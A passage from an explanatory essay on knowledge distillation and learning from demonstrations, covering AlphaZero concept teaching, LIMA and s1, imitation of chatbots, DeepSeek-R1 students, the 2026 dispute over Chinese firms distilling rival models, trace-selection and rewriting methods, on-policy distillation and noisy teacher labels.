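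Suppose the network used only three numbers, (2, 5, 1) in the chosen line and (2, 3, 4) in the rejected one. The concept vector (0, 1, 0) works because it scores the chosen line higher, at 5 against 3. The vector (1, 1, 0) also works, with scores of 7 and 5, but its first entry only adds 2 to both. The method selects the first vector because it minimises the sum of the entries' absolute values, which tends to turn useless entries into zeros. But (0, 0, −1) fits just as well, with scores of −1 and −4. To rule out accidental fits, the researchers compare the chosen line with several rejected ones that branch off at different moves. Where AlphaZero's plan is to prevent something, they reverse the comparison and look for a concept that is weaker in the chosen line.

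The teaching examples for a concept, which the researchers call prototypes, are other positions where the same vector separates AlphaZero's chosen line from a rejected one at every step. For concepts that appear in a single position, an earlier version of the study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues' *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), instead uses the 2.5% of positions with the highest concept scores. The researchers used single-position concepts only to check the method against ideas that people had already labelled.

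The student had to understand chess but not the concept, so it was a copy of AlphaZero saved earlier in training. For each concept, the student was the latest copy that agreed with the teacher on the best move in fewer than 20% of the test prototypes. It was then trained to match the teacher's move probabilities on one set of prototypes and tested on another.

This selection removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. A further filter removed 27.1% of the remainder, keeping only concepts that vectors from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct better than vectors from human games could. Fewer than 20 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters. The experiment therefore shows that some of AlphaZero's concepts are teachable, but not that a typical one is.

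As a control, Schut and colleagues trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, labelled by the same teacher. It improved much less than the student trained on the prototypes, so the difference can't be explained by exposure to a stronger player's moves, though that might have helped a little. Training on the prototypes also led to more improvement on random positions, so part of their advantage was that they were more useful for learning chess in general.

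After 50 epochs, or passes through a small set of prototypes, the student agreed with the teacher on unseen prototypes as often as AlphaZero did after far more self-play. The 2023 version gives the equivalent as 10,000 to 100,000 training iterations, and the 2025 version as 10,000 to 250,000. An epoch and an iteration are different amounts of work, and the student caught up on only one concept, not on chess as a whole. The comparison is still useful because AlphaZero's ordinary training took a long time to produce the same moves.

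That makes it more likely that the student gained new knowledge, but the selection rule doesn't establish this, because a student that chooses the teacher's move less than 20% of the time might still rank it second. Schut and colleagues didn't report how often the student would have found the move with many attempts or a deeper search. The student had the same design and training history as its teacher, so their representations were probably much better aligned than those of two unrelated models.

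### Teaching grandmasters

All four human students held or had held world championship titles. Each student first tried four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
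|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Everyone improved, and the combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Performance improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12 for that average, which looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, the standard error can't be much below 0.32. The gain may still be more than luck, but the evidence is weaker than it would be if the published standard error were right.

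No grandmaster studied random AlphaZero positions for comparison, so the human experiment lacks the control that made the other experiment convincing. The second set of puzzles might have been easier than the first. Schut and colleagues also suggest that the first set may have only primed the players to look for strange moves. That would be elicitation, because the players would be applying skills they already had to moves they would normally have dismissed.

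One of the puzzles illustrates the difficulty. AlphaZero moves its bishop to a square where Black can attack it with a pawn, then retreats it to the square the grandmaster had originally chosen. This apparently wasteful detour draws the pawn forward, which weakens Black's king and makes a later queen sacrifice work. Without the pawn's advance, the sacrifice loses. Grandmasters know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but they lacked the idea of combining the two here. One player's score on this concept rose from zero to two out of four. Schut and colleagues suggest that people have fixed expectations about which ideas suit which positions, and that AlphaZero combines ideas more freely. If so, the new knowledge was about when to use ideas the players already had.

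### A thousand good examples

The strongest claims for elicitation come from research on language models. In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-weight model on only 1,000 questions and answers, written by people rather than a teacher model. Human judges rated its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. The researchers' "superficial alignment hypothesis" is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, the long general training on text that comes first, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people.

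Two other results support the view that the student shows what it already had. With a smaller model, increasing the number of examples from 2,000 to 32,000 did not improve the quality of its answers. Adding just 30 conversations to the original 1,000 examples raised the share of excellent replies in long conversations from 45% to 76%, and 30 examples are very unlikely to have taught a model to converse from nothing.

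Style and format are the easiest things to elicit, so the hypothesis became more surprising when researchers extended it to mathematics. Muennighoff and colleagues explained their s1 results by suggesting that pretraining had already given the model the ability to reason and that their 1,000 demonstrations activated it. Consistent with this, a student trained on all 59,000 demonstrations solved only one more AIME problem than one trained on the chosen 1,000.

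*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) made a similar case with 817 worked solutions, which brought a 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model to 57.1% on the same test. A model of the same size from an earlier Qwen generation, pretrained on much less mathematics, reached only about 10% with the same approach. The training examples were practically the same, so the difference must have come from what the students had already learned.

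This is good evidence that pretraining was necessary, but not that the demonstrations added nothing. A mathematics graduate learns more from an advanced lecture than a school pupil does, but that doesn't mean the graduate already knew its contents. To show that the ability was already there, someone would have to find it in the original model, for example by giving that model many attempts. The filter in s1 is evidence against this, because it removed any question that the student could already answer when tested.

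A weaker version of the hypothesis fits the evidence better. A small set of demonstrations contains too little mathematics to have supplied most of what the student used afterwards. But it can teach a habit, such as working for longer and checking each step, that lets the student apply what it already knows to problems it used to fail. Whether that habit counts as new knowledge is the same question that the long-multiplication problem raised.

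### Copying a chatbot

If demonstrations mainly teach style, a student that imitates a better model should learn to sound like it without becoming as capable. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). At the time, several groups had fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues trained their own imitators, with 1.5 to 13 billion weights, on increasing amounts of this data.

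Crowd workers rated about 70% of the students' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But in tests of factual knowledge, coding and general problem-solving, more imitation data brought little or no improvement on tasks that the data didn't specifically cover. The students had picked up ChatGPT's confident tone and tidy structure, which made their mistakes harder to notice. Starting with a larger pretrained model helped much more than adding imitation data.

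Imitating ChatGPT on a narrow task worked better than imitating it broadly. On a test of factual questions, the 13-billion-weight model scored 20% before fine-tuning and 15% after training on a broad range of ChatGPT's conversations. When the researchers instead trained it on ChatGPT's answers to questions like those in the test, it scored 27%, not far below ChatGPT's 31%. Some of this gain may be elicitation, since the training questions mostly covered different facts and could have taught the student to give short, direct answers.

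The result also weakens the evidence from *LIMA*, which relied heavily on people's preferences between answers. If judges can mistake style for ability, a model rated highly after training on 1,000 examples may not have the ability at all, so the rating doesn't show that the model had it before training.

### What worked reasoning changed

The demonstrations of 2023 mostly contained finished answers. Reasoning models, which appeared in late 2024, try approaches and correct mistakes in writing before they answer, and their students can learn from this working as well as the answer. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller models on about 800,000 examples produced with its reasoning model R1. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion weights, scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, while GPT-4o, a much larger model without this kind of training, scored 9.3%. The test checks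 only the final number, so style can't explain the student's higher score.

DeepSeek also trained the same 32-billion-weight starting model in two ways. It scored 72.6% after learning from R1's demonstrations and 47.0% after extensive reinforcement learning without a teacher. If the starting model had already been close to having this ability, reinforcement learning might have brought it out just as well. The distilled model also did far better than the s1 student of the same size, so the levelling-off in s1 was not the limit of what such a student could learn from demonstrations. However, DeepSeek used a different teacher as well as a larger dataset.

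The many-attempts test supports acquisition more directly. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues gave models up to hundreds of attempts at each problem. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better on the first attempt, but with enough attempts the original models caught up and often overtook them. This fits elicitation, because training had made existing solutions more frequent without adding many new ones. By contrast, a model distilled from R1 stayed ahead of its original model however many attempts both had, and could solve problems that the original almost never solved.

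The imitation critique still holds for the students it was based on, but it doesn't apply to worked reasoning in the same way. One likely reason is that a method carries over to other problems, while a fact usually doesn't. A solution that shows how to count cases without counting any twice helps with hundreds of problems, but knowing the length of one river doesn't help a student work out the length of another. How much a student gains also depends on whether the teacher's worked solutions suit it, so whoever chooses the demonstrations has to take the student into account.

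### The dispute over copying rivals' models

In 2026, how much ability demonstrations can transfer became a political question. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic argued that distillation lets competitors acquire powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them. OpenAI made similar accusations against DeepSeek to a congressional committee, and Just Security concluded that China's apparent efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone".

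In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert considers how much the exchanges could have helped the companies. He thinks DeepSeek's share, about 150,000 exchanges, would have a negligible effect on its next model. He takes Moonshot's 3.4 million and MiniMax's 13 million more seriously. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he estimates that together they would total 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an open model he worked on. He thinks this much data could meaningfully improve a model's later training, but that it wasn't a crucial factor in the companies' abilities. Working out how to use the text is itself a research problem, and some teachers' outputs unexpectedly make the student worse.

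The American government takes a much stronger position. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) named six companies and called distillation "the critical core" of their model development. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But a company might collect a lot of data because it is cheap, even if each additional example adds little. The advisory says distillation made development faster and cheaper, but it does not estimate how well any of the models would have performed without it.

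Some of the details are also hard to reconcile with the conclusion. The advisory's list of teachers for DeepSeek's R1 and V3 models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. R1 came out in January 2025, so these teachers could have influenced only later versions and can't explain the abilities that made R1 famous.

The case of Moonshot's Kimi K3 is even less clear. In July, the White House technology official Michael Kratsios alleged that the company had targeted Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, with large-scale distillation (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers replied that there was no evidence for the claim, and some pointed to K3's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). Lambert thinks Fable 5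 appeared too late to have had much effect on K3, but the September advisory lists it as a significant source of K3's training data. Even if the advisory is right, it doesn't show how much K3 learned from that data. EconoTimes (2026) likewise reports in *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* that the official and company disclosures, taken together, don't quantify distillation's role in China's AI sector.

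Some Chinese models have introduced themselves as Claude, but this doesn't establish whether they gained new knowledge from it. Lambert explains that models trained to predict text pick up phrases that appear regularly in it. A student that gives its teacher's name was probably trained on its teacher's text, but the chatbot imitators of 2023 showed that a student can copy a teacher's style without gaining its abilities. The teacher's reasoning is more valuable. Lambert says that the data would be very hard to train on without it, and American companies generally hide it from users. The agencies list extracting this reasoning among the more advanced tactics, which suggests that the companies involved also consider it worth the effort.

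*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) offers the most detailed argument that the transfer is small. It was written by a developer at Zyphra, a company that also trains on other models' outputs. It accepts that such data is an efficient way to get a model started on reasoning, but argues that the large improvements come afterwards, from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, where the student learns from its own attempts. Without a teacher, a company could have its model attempt each problem many times and train on the successes, or it could pay human experts to write solutions, though either would be less efficient.

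DeepSeek's own experiments come closest to testing this argument. R1-Zero, a large model that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning with no demonstrations, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% on AIME 2024. R1, which started with a few thousand demonstrations and had several further stages of training, reached 79.8%. A strong student evidently didn't need a teacher for most of the improvement, but the 32-billion-weight model did much better with one. The comparison is imperfect because pretraining data from the web can include other models' reasoning. The Zyphra developer raises this doubt about Microsoft's claim to have developed a model's reasoning from scratch.

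Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the student sometimes gets right. If the student solves a problem 2% of the time, a few hundred attempts will produce several successes to reward. If it succeeds once in ten million attempts, a few hundred will almost certainly produce none, and a few demonstrations that raise the rate to 2% could make all the later progress possible. The demonstrations would barely change the score at first, so measuring the student's improvement straight after fine-tuning would greatly understate their value. The Zyphra developer says that getting the first successes is rarely the real obstacle, and that building varied problems and reliable checks is harder. Lambert sees more value in demonstrations when a company enters a new field, and gives the example of CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American laboratories were far ahead.

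## Choosing demonstrations for language models

Many demonstrations used to train language models now contain a reasoning trace, the working a model writes before its final answer. A trace can run to thousands of tokens, and two correct traces for the same problem can look very different, so whoever builds the training set has to decide which model should write the traces and which to keep.

The model that solves the most problems may not produce the best demonstrations. Developers train reasoning models mainly by rewarding correct answers, as Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories*, and that reward does nothing to make the models' reasoning easy to learn from. A trace that includes three failed approaches gets the same reward as a direct one if both end with the same answer.

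### Small students and long traces

In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained ten student models on solutions to the same 7,500 mathematics problems. One set of solutions came from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model that writes long traces, and another from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary model of the same size that writes short ones. They also compared two teachers from the same family, one with 72 billion weights and one with 3 billion. The table gives average scores on five mathematics tests for half of the students.

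| Student | Long traces | Short traces | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Students with up to 3 billion weights did better with short traces, and larger ones did better with long traces. Li and colleagues call this the learnability gap. Their evidence on teacher size is weaker. Only the three smallest students, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights, did better with the small teacher, and one of them by less than a point. The 3B student was the same model as the small teacher, and it learned about as much from its own solutions as from those of a model 24 times its size.

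A 1.5-billion-weight model specialised in mathematics had much less trouble with long traces than a general model of the same size, so size isn't the only cause of the gap. This suggests that small students often lack the knowledge to follow long traces. The 3B student scored higher with a mix of one long trace for every four short ones (45.9) than with either kind alone.

The amount of data may matter too. The learnability gap was found in small students trained on a few thousand examples, and they might learn more from long traces if they had more data. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-weight student learned a great deal from R1's long traces, but it had about 800,000 examples, over a hundred times as many.

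In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, Lù and Reddy (2026) found a related pattern outside mathematics when they trained a 9-billion-weight model to operate websites, using Gemini 3 Pro as the teacher. The teacher completed more tasks when they set it to think less. Its shorter reasoning traces may also have been easier to learn from, but the experiment can't separate that effect from the teacher's higher success rate. The student still needed some reasoning in its demonstrations, since removing the traces cut its success rate from 41.5% to 33.6%. A newer teacher wasn't necessarily better either. On the map website, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 45% of the tasks, while the older Gemini 3 Pro completed 78%.

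### Eleven teachers and five students

The largest comparison of this kind is *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, in which Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) paired 11 teachers with five students. Each teacher wrote a trace for each of 5,000 mathematics problems, and each student trained separately on each teacher's traces. The researchers repeated the whole process three times. The table shows average scores on four mathematics tests for seven of the teachers and four of the students.

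| Teacher | Weights | Teacher's own score | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671B | 91.1 | 77.1 | 28.1 | 47.3 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 235B | 91.2 | 71.8 | 22.0 | 45.0 | 26.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120B | 88.3 | 66.7 | 15.2 | 40.7 | 22.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 32B | 85.2 | 77.4 | 27.1 | 52.0 | 33.0 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 14B | 72.7 | 54.1 | 14.5 | 35.2 | 18.2 |
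| Qwen3-8B | 8B | 82.5 | 74.6 | 26.5 | 52.0 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 4B | 87.3 | 76.8 | 28.2 | 51.8 | 33.3 |

The Qwen2.5-7B student scored 47.3 with DeepSeek-R1 as its teacher and 52.0 with Qwen3-8B, even though Qwen3-8B is about one-eightieth of R1's size and scored nearly nine points lower than R1. A teacher's size was almost no help in predicting how well its students would do, and its own test score was little help.

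Yang and colleagues conclude that traces have to suit the particular student. The table partly supports this. R1 was close to the best teacher for the 14B student but well behind for the 3B one. But the teacher rankings were also quite similar across students. Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus was the worst teacher for all five, and QwQ-32B was among the best four for all five. Some traces are evidently better teaching material for almost any student, though the fit with a particular student also matters.

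### The rank-surprisal ratio

Training a student on every candidate teacher's traces to find the best ones takes a lot of compute. A common shortcut is to prefer traces to which the student already assigns a high probability. Yang and colleagues found that this works poorly, because such traces mostly contain what the student would have written anyway. They propose a measure that combines two quantities, both computed by running the student once over the trace.

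The surprisal of a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the student gives it at that point in the text. Its rank is one plus the number of tokens the student gives a higher probability. The four tokens below are invented, but a student could produce numbers like these at different points in a solution.

| Token | Probability | Surprisal | Rank | Rank ÷ surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A closing bracket | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 | 99.5 |
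| The student's usual next step | 0.60 | 0.51 | 1 | 1.96 |
| "Wait", where the student would usually go on | 0.05 | 3.00 | 3 | 1.00 |
| An unfamiliar symbol | 0.0005 | 7.60 | 90 | 11.84 |

When the student trains on written answers, each step raises the score of the teacher's token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the student gives that token. This factor is only 0.01 for the closing bracket, so the student learns almost nothing from it. The factor is 0.95 for "Wait" and even larger for the unfamiliar symbol. However, the student ranks 89 other tokens above the symbol, which suggests that it has no existing pattern to build on. "Wait" is improbable but still ranks third, and it belongs to a pattern that the student has seen before but rarely uses.

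A good trace should therefore combine high surprisal with low rank numbers, which makes the ratio of rank to surprisal small. Averaging the ratio over all the tokens in a trace doesn't work, because predictable tokens like the bracket have enormous ratios and swamp the rest. Yang and colleagues instead weight each token's ratio by its surprisal. With r for rank and s for surprisal, the surprisals in the numerator cancel:

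Σ s × (r / s) ÷ Σ s = Σ r ÷ Σ s

The rank-surprisal ratio of a trace is the sum of its tokens' ranks divided by the sum of their surprisals, and lower is better. A trace made of the bracket and "Wait" scores (1 + 3) / (0.01 + 3.00), or 1.33. The bracket followed by the student's usual step scores 3.84, and the bracket followed by the unfamiliar symbol scores 11.96. The measure therefore ranks the trace that is new to the student but within its reach first, the familiar trace second, and the one with the unfamiliar symbol last. Ranks above 100 count as 100, since a token ranked 200th is about as foreign to the student as one ranked 50,000th.

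For each student, Yang and colleagues ranked the 11 teachers twice, once by this ratio and once by the student's score after training. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.86. It was 0.49 when the first ranking used surprisal alone, 0.59 when it used rank alone, and 0.23 when it used the teacher's own test score.

The ratio was also useful for choosing data. The researchers had 33 traces for each problem, three from each of 11 teachers, and kept the one with the lowest ratio for the student. The Qwen2.5-7B student scored 53.2 after training on these, compared with 45.7 for traces picked at random and 46.4 for the traces with the lowest surprisal. Training on traces from the best single teacher gave 52.0, so choosing trace by trace added only about a point. The main benefit is not having to train the student 11 times to find that teacher. A sample of 200 traces from each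 teacher was enough to estimate the ratio.

Each correlation was calculated from only 11 sets of traces, all about mathematics. The average correlation also depends on the cap on ranks, and falls to 0.70 if the cap is 50 instead of 100 or if there is no cap. Yang and colleagues have no theory of why the ratio works, so anyone who uses it for another subject would have to check the cap again. The ratio is practical to use because it requires only the student's probabilities for the text, with no measurement of representational alignment.

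### Rewriting traces for the student

Selection can't help if no teacher has written a suitable trace. Three methods from October and November 2026 change the traces themselves.

Luo and colleagues trained a small model to rewrite the working in R1's traces without the failed steps, which are attempts that R1 made and then abandoned, while keeping the answer the same. During training, a rewrite earned a high reward if the student model assigned the new working a high probability and gave the answer about the same probabilities as it did with the original working. A rewrite earned nothing if a failed step remained or if the text mentioned the editing. The researchers then used the small model to rewrite the 8,819 traces with failed steps in a training set of 30,000.

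Compared with training on the original traces, this raised the average mathematics score of all three students by about 2.4 points. Replacing only the traces that had failed steps with clean ones from the same teacher raised the Qwen2.5-7B student's score by 0.9 points. A Llama student gained 2.5 points from traces that Luo and colleagues had rewritten to suit it, and 1.6 points from traces they had rewritten to suit the Qwen student. These results indicate that much of the benefit came from tidier working that would suit most students, and the rest from fitting the traces to the individual student.

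The larger reported gain, from 56.3 to 71.1 on questions outside mathematics, comes mostly from avoiding a loss. The Qwen student scored 70.0 on those questions before any of this training, and training on R1's original traces lowered its score. Replacing the traces that contained failed steps with traces from the small model the rewriter was built from protected the score almost as well, at 70.5, but didn't improve the student's mathematics.

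*TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) keeps the teacher's answer but replaces its reasoning. Wang trained a generator on the traces of a large Qwen model to write Qwen-style reasoning leading to any given answer. A second model learned to tell real Qwen traces from generated ones, and the generator trained against it. Wang then fine-tuned a 9-billion-weight Qwen student on two versions of the same 5,000 examples. Both versions had the same questions and the same answers from Claude Fable 5, but one had Fable 5's own reasoning and the other had the generated reasoning.

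The student trained on the generated reasoning scored 68.3% on one programming test and 59.5% on another, while the student trained on the teacher's own reasoning scored 64.6% and 52.4%. The first difference is six problems out of 164 and comes from one training run of each version. During its run, the score of the student trained on Fable 5's reasoning fell from 66% to 34% and then recovered to 65%. The second difference is more convincing because the student trained on the generated reasoning scored higher at every point where Wang measured. Even so, the two sets of reasoning may differ in more than style, for example in how directly they lead to the answer.

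The third method begins with the student's mistakes. In *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation*, Zhu, Wang and Shen (2026) have the student attempt each problem five times. Suppose the right answer is 15. If the student answers 12, 12, 12, 12 and 15, it has a stubborn error. If it answers 12, 9, 30, 7 and 15, it has no stable method. If it is wrong only once or twice, the error is sporadic. This diagnosis is much cruder than identifying a particular misconception, but it is enough to choose between three instructions for the teacher. For a stubborn error, the teacher addresses the wrong idea in several ways. For an unstable student, it supplies a complete method, and for a sporadic error, it changes as little as possible.

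The teacher writes five corrections, and the researchers discard any with a wrong answer. They then choose the remaining correction whose first eight sentences after the student's mistake have the highest average log-probability under the student. They ignore later sentences because almost any correction is easy to continue once the mistake has been fixed.

Every candidate here corrects a problem that the student got wrong, so each contains something the student needs. It therefore makes sense to pick the one the student can follow most easily, even though this seems to contradict Yang and colleagues, who found that high-probability traces teach little.

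The table shows the Llama-3.1-8B student's average on five mathematics tests. The first four rows use the same problems.

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Teacher's ordinary solutions | 75.9 |
| Tailored corrections, chosen at random | 76.6 |
| Tailored corrections, chosen by all the sentences | 77.3 |
| Tailored corrections, chosen by the first eight sentences | 79.0 |
| Corrections from one uniform instruction, chosen by the first eight sentences | 72.9 |

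The uniform instruction, to change every wrong attempt as little as possible, produced worse results than the teacher's ordinary solutions. Correcting a student's work is therefore not always better than showing the student how to solve the problem. Four of the five tests consist of fairly simple word problems. On the fifth and hardest, an earlier method of learning from corrections scored 48.8, against 46.2 for Zhu, Wang and Shen's method, even after they enlarged their training set to the same size.

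### When the student leaves the teacher's path

Even well-chosen traces cover only situations that the teacher gets into, so they seldom show how to recover from the student's mistakes. After an early mistake, the student is working from text unlike anything in its training, which makes another mistake more likely. This problem, called compounding error, gets worse as the output gets longer. A student that makes a mistake once in 1,000 tokens on average has a 37% chance of writing 1,000 tokens without one, but less than a 1% chance of writing 5,000.

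On-policy distillation avoids this because the teacher scores the student's own attempts. The score for each token compares the probability that the teacher would have given it with the student's own:

score = ln teacher(token) − ln student(token)

Training makes tokens with negative scores less likely. In the earlier photograph example, Student A gave "cat" a probability of 0.30 and the teacher gave it 0.05. When Student A answers "cat", the score is ln(0.05 / 0.30), or −1.79. Student A gave "wolf" a probability of 0.50 and the teacher gave it 0.70, so the score for that answer is +0.34.

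The score averages −0.32 over Student A's own answers. Its negative, 0.32, is the KL divergence with teacher and student exchanged. This reversed divergence weights each answer by how often the student gives it, so the student's frequent mistakes count most. Ordinary distillation uses the teacher's frequencies instead, so "cat" counts for little.

Lu illustrates the scores with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, which a small student model treated as pure arithmetic. The teacher's probabilities penalised the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, because it followed predictably from the earlier tokens.

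The savings can be large. Lu cites results from Alibaba's Qwen3 team, which took an 8-billion-weight student already trained on demonstrations and trained it further in two ways.

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

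The comparison does not include training the teacher. In Lu's own version, training on 400,000 demonstrations brought a student to 60% on AIME, and on-policy distillation on about 77,000 prompts then raised it to 70%. He estimates that reaching 70% with demonstrations alone would have taken about 2 million of them. On that estimate, on-policy distillation takes about a ninth of the computation if the demonstrations already exist and a thirtieth if the teacher has to write them. Both figures depend on extending a trend to five times as much data as he used.

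As in reinforcement learning, the student needs a reasonable starting point, because the teacher can only score what the student writes. Lu therefore trains the student on demonstrations before using on-policy distillation. Like soft labels, it requires access to the teacher's probabilities.

Having the student write new attempts throughout training also takes a lot of compute, especially when the attempts are long. In *Fast and Effective On-Policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues found that the training signal is stronger early in each attempt, which suggests that a student may not have to finish every one.

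The method also does not always raise accuracy. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a system for training language models, reports that on-policy distillation alone can shorten a student's answers by more than half without reliably changing how many are right. One popular variant replaces the separate teacher with a copy of the student that can see the solution. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026), Kaur, Ri and colleagues tested this variant on five reasoning models and found that it made them worse on long traces.

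The usual version scores each token separately, which may be a weakness. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) calls this approach myopic because it ignores how a token affects the rest of the solution. In *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues at Apple say it is still unclear when the teacher's scores help or do harm, and which teacher to use.

On-policy distillation is a borderline case of teaching by chosen examples, because the student produces the examples and nobody selects a teaching set. Even the choice of problems can matter little. Lu trained a student on 5,120 of its own attempts at a single calculus question, using a version of the same model that had been through reinforcement learning to score them. The student came close to that teacher's score on AIME.

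*Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) describes the most common version, in which the teacher scores only the tokens that the student wrote. Student A would learn that "cat" was a poor answer without seeing the teacher's answer, so it would get no demonstration. If the teacher marked only the finished attempt as right or wrong, the method would be ordinary reinforcement learning. The corrections that Zhu, Wang and Shen use are still chosen demonstrations, although the student's mistakes determine where each correction begins.

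### Examples in the prompt

Familiarity also matters when the student only reads demonstrations in its prompt. Zhao, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are In-context Teachers for Knowledge Reasoning*, gave models five questions with answers and explanations, then tested them on new questions. They varied who wrote the explanations. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the five students.

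| Who wrote the explanations | Llama2-7B | Mistral-7B | Phi3-mini | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (answers only) | 28.4 | 31.8 | 49.5 | 41.1 |
| People | 27.3 | 38.2 | 53.3 | 55.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 18.1 | 43.1 | 57.7 | 57.5 |
| The student itself | 30.6 | 44.2 | 57.1 | 57.5 |

Four of the five student models did best with their own explanations. Llama2-7B did much worse with explanations from GPT-3.5, a far stronger model, than with no explanations. In general, the more a teacher's wording overlapped with the student's own explanations, the better the student did.

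That correlation could have another cause, so Zhao and colleagues tested it by fine-tuning teachers on 500 of the student's explanations and having them write new ones. With Mistral-7B as the teacher, Phi3-mini's score rose from 54.4% to 59.3%, higher than when Phi3-mini used its own explanations. After the same kind of fine-tuning, Mistral-7B also taught GPT-3.5, which scored about five points higher than it had with human teachers. Not every teacher improved as much, and Llama2-7B remained less effective.

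The explanations didn't have to be correct to help. When GPT-3.5 wrote explanations for randomly chosen wrong answers and then used them as examples, it scored 59.4% on medical questions, compared with 59.6% when the examples explained the right answers. Since their conclusions were false, these examples must have helped mainly by showing a way of reasoning.

Correctness matters more when the student can reuse the method in the example. Ning, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Learn by Teaching for Better Reasoning?*, judged worked solutions by how well they taught. GPT-4o wrote 256 solutions to each of 181 mathematics problems. The student, a smaller model called GPT-4o mini, read one solution at a time and then attempted three variants of the problem with different numbers. The researchers grouped the solutions by final answer and added up the student's scores for each group. The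 answer with the highest total was correct for 96.7% of the problems, compared with 91.7% for GPT-4o's most common answer.

The comparison gives the new method a slight advantage, because marking the student's work requires the right answers to the variants. The gain also disappeared when the test problems were less similar to the original. But the comparison shows that correct solutions tend to teach better than wrong ones on closely related problems. In a programming version of the experiment, a student that read a program with faulty logic copied the fault into its own program.

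## When the teacher is wrong

A wrong demonstration sometimes harms the student, as the faulty program in the last section did, but not always. When a teacher labels thousands of examples, the harm depends on how many mistakes it makes and whether they follow a pattern.

Suppose a teacher labels photographs as wolves or huskies and gets 80% of them right. Its errors could be random, as if it flipped one label in five regardless of what the photograph showed. They could also be systematic. For example, if 20% of the photographs show huskies in snow, the teacher might call all of those wolves and label the rest correctly.

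A student might see 25 photographs of huskies in snow, treat them as alike and give them all their most common label. With random flips, about five of the 25 labels are wrong, and the chance that most are wrong is only about one in 2,700. If the same holds for other groups of photographs, the student gets almost everything right, even though a fifth of its training labels were wrong. With the systematic error, all 25 labels are "wolf", so the student learns that huskies in snow are wolves. Its accuracy stays at 80%, and more photographs from the same teacher only reinforce the mistake.

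Averaging helps only if the student treats the photographs as a group. A student that memorised each label separately would keep the random errors too.

A teacher can also have no information about some cases. If it guesses at random, a student that averages its labels will do no better than chance on those cases. If it always guesses the same way, it introduces a systematic error. If it leaves those cases out, the student has to rely on its earlier training or generalize from the other cases.

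### A weak teacher and a strong student

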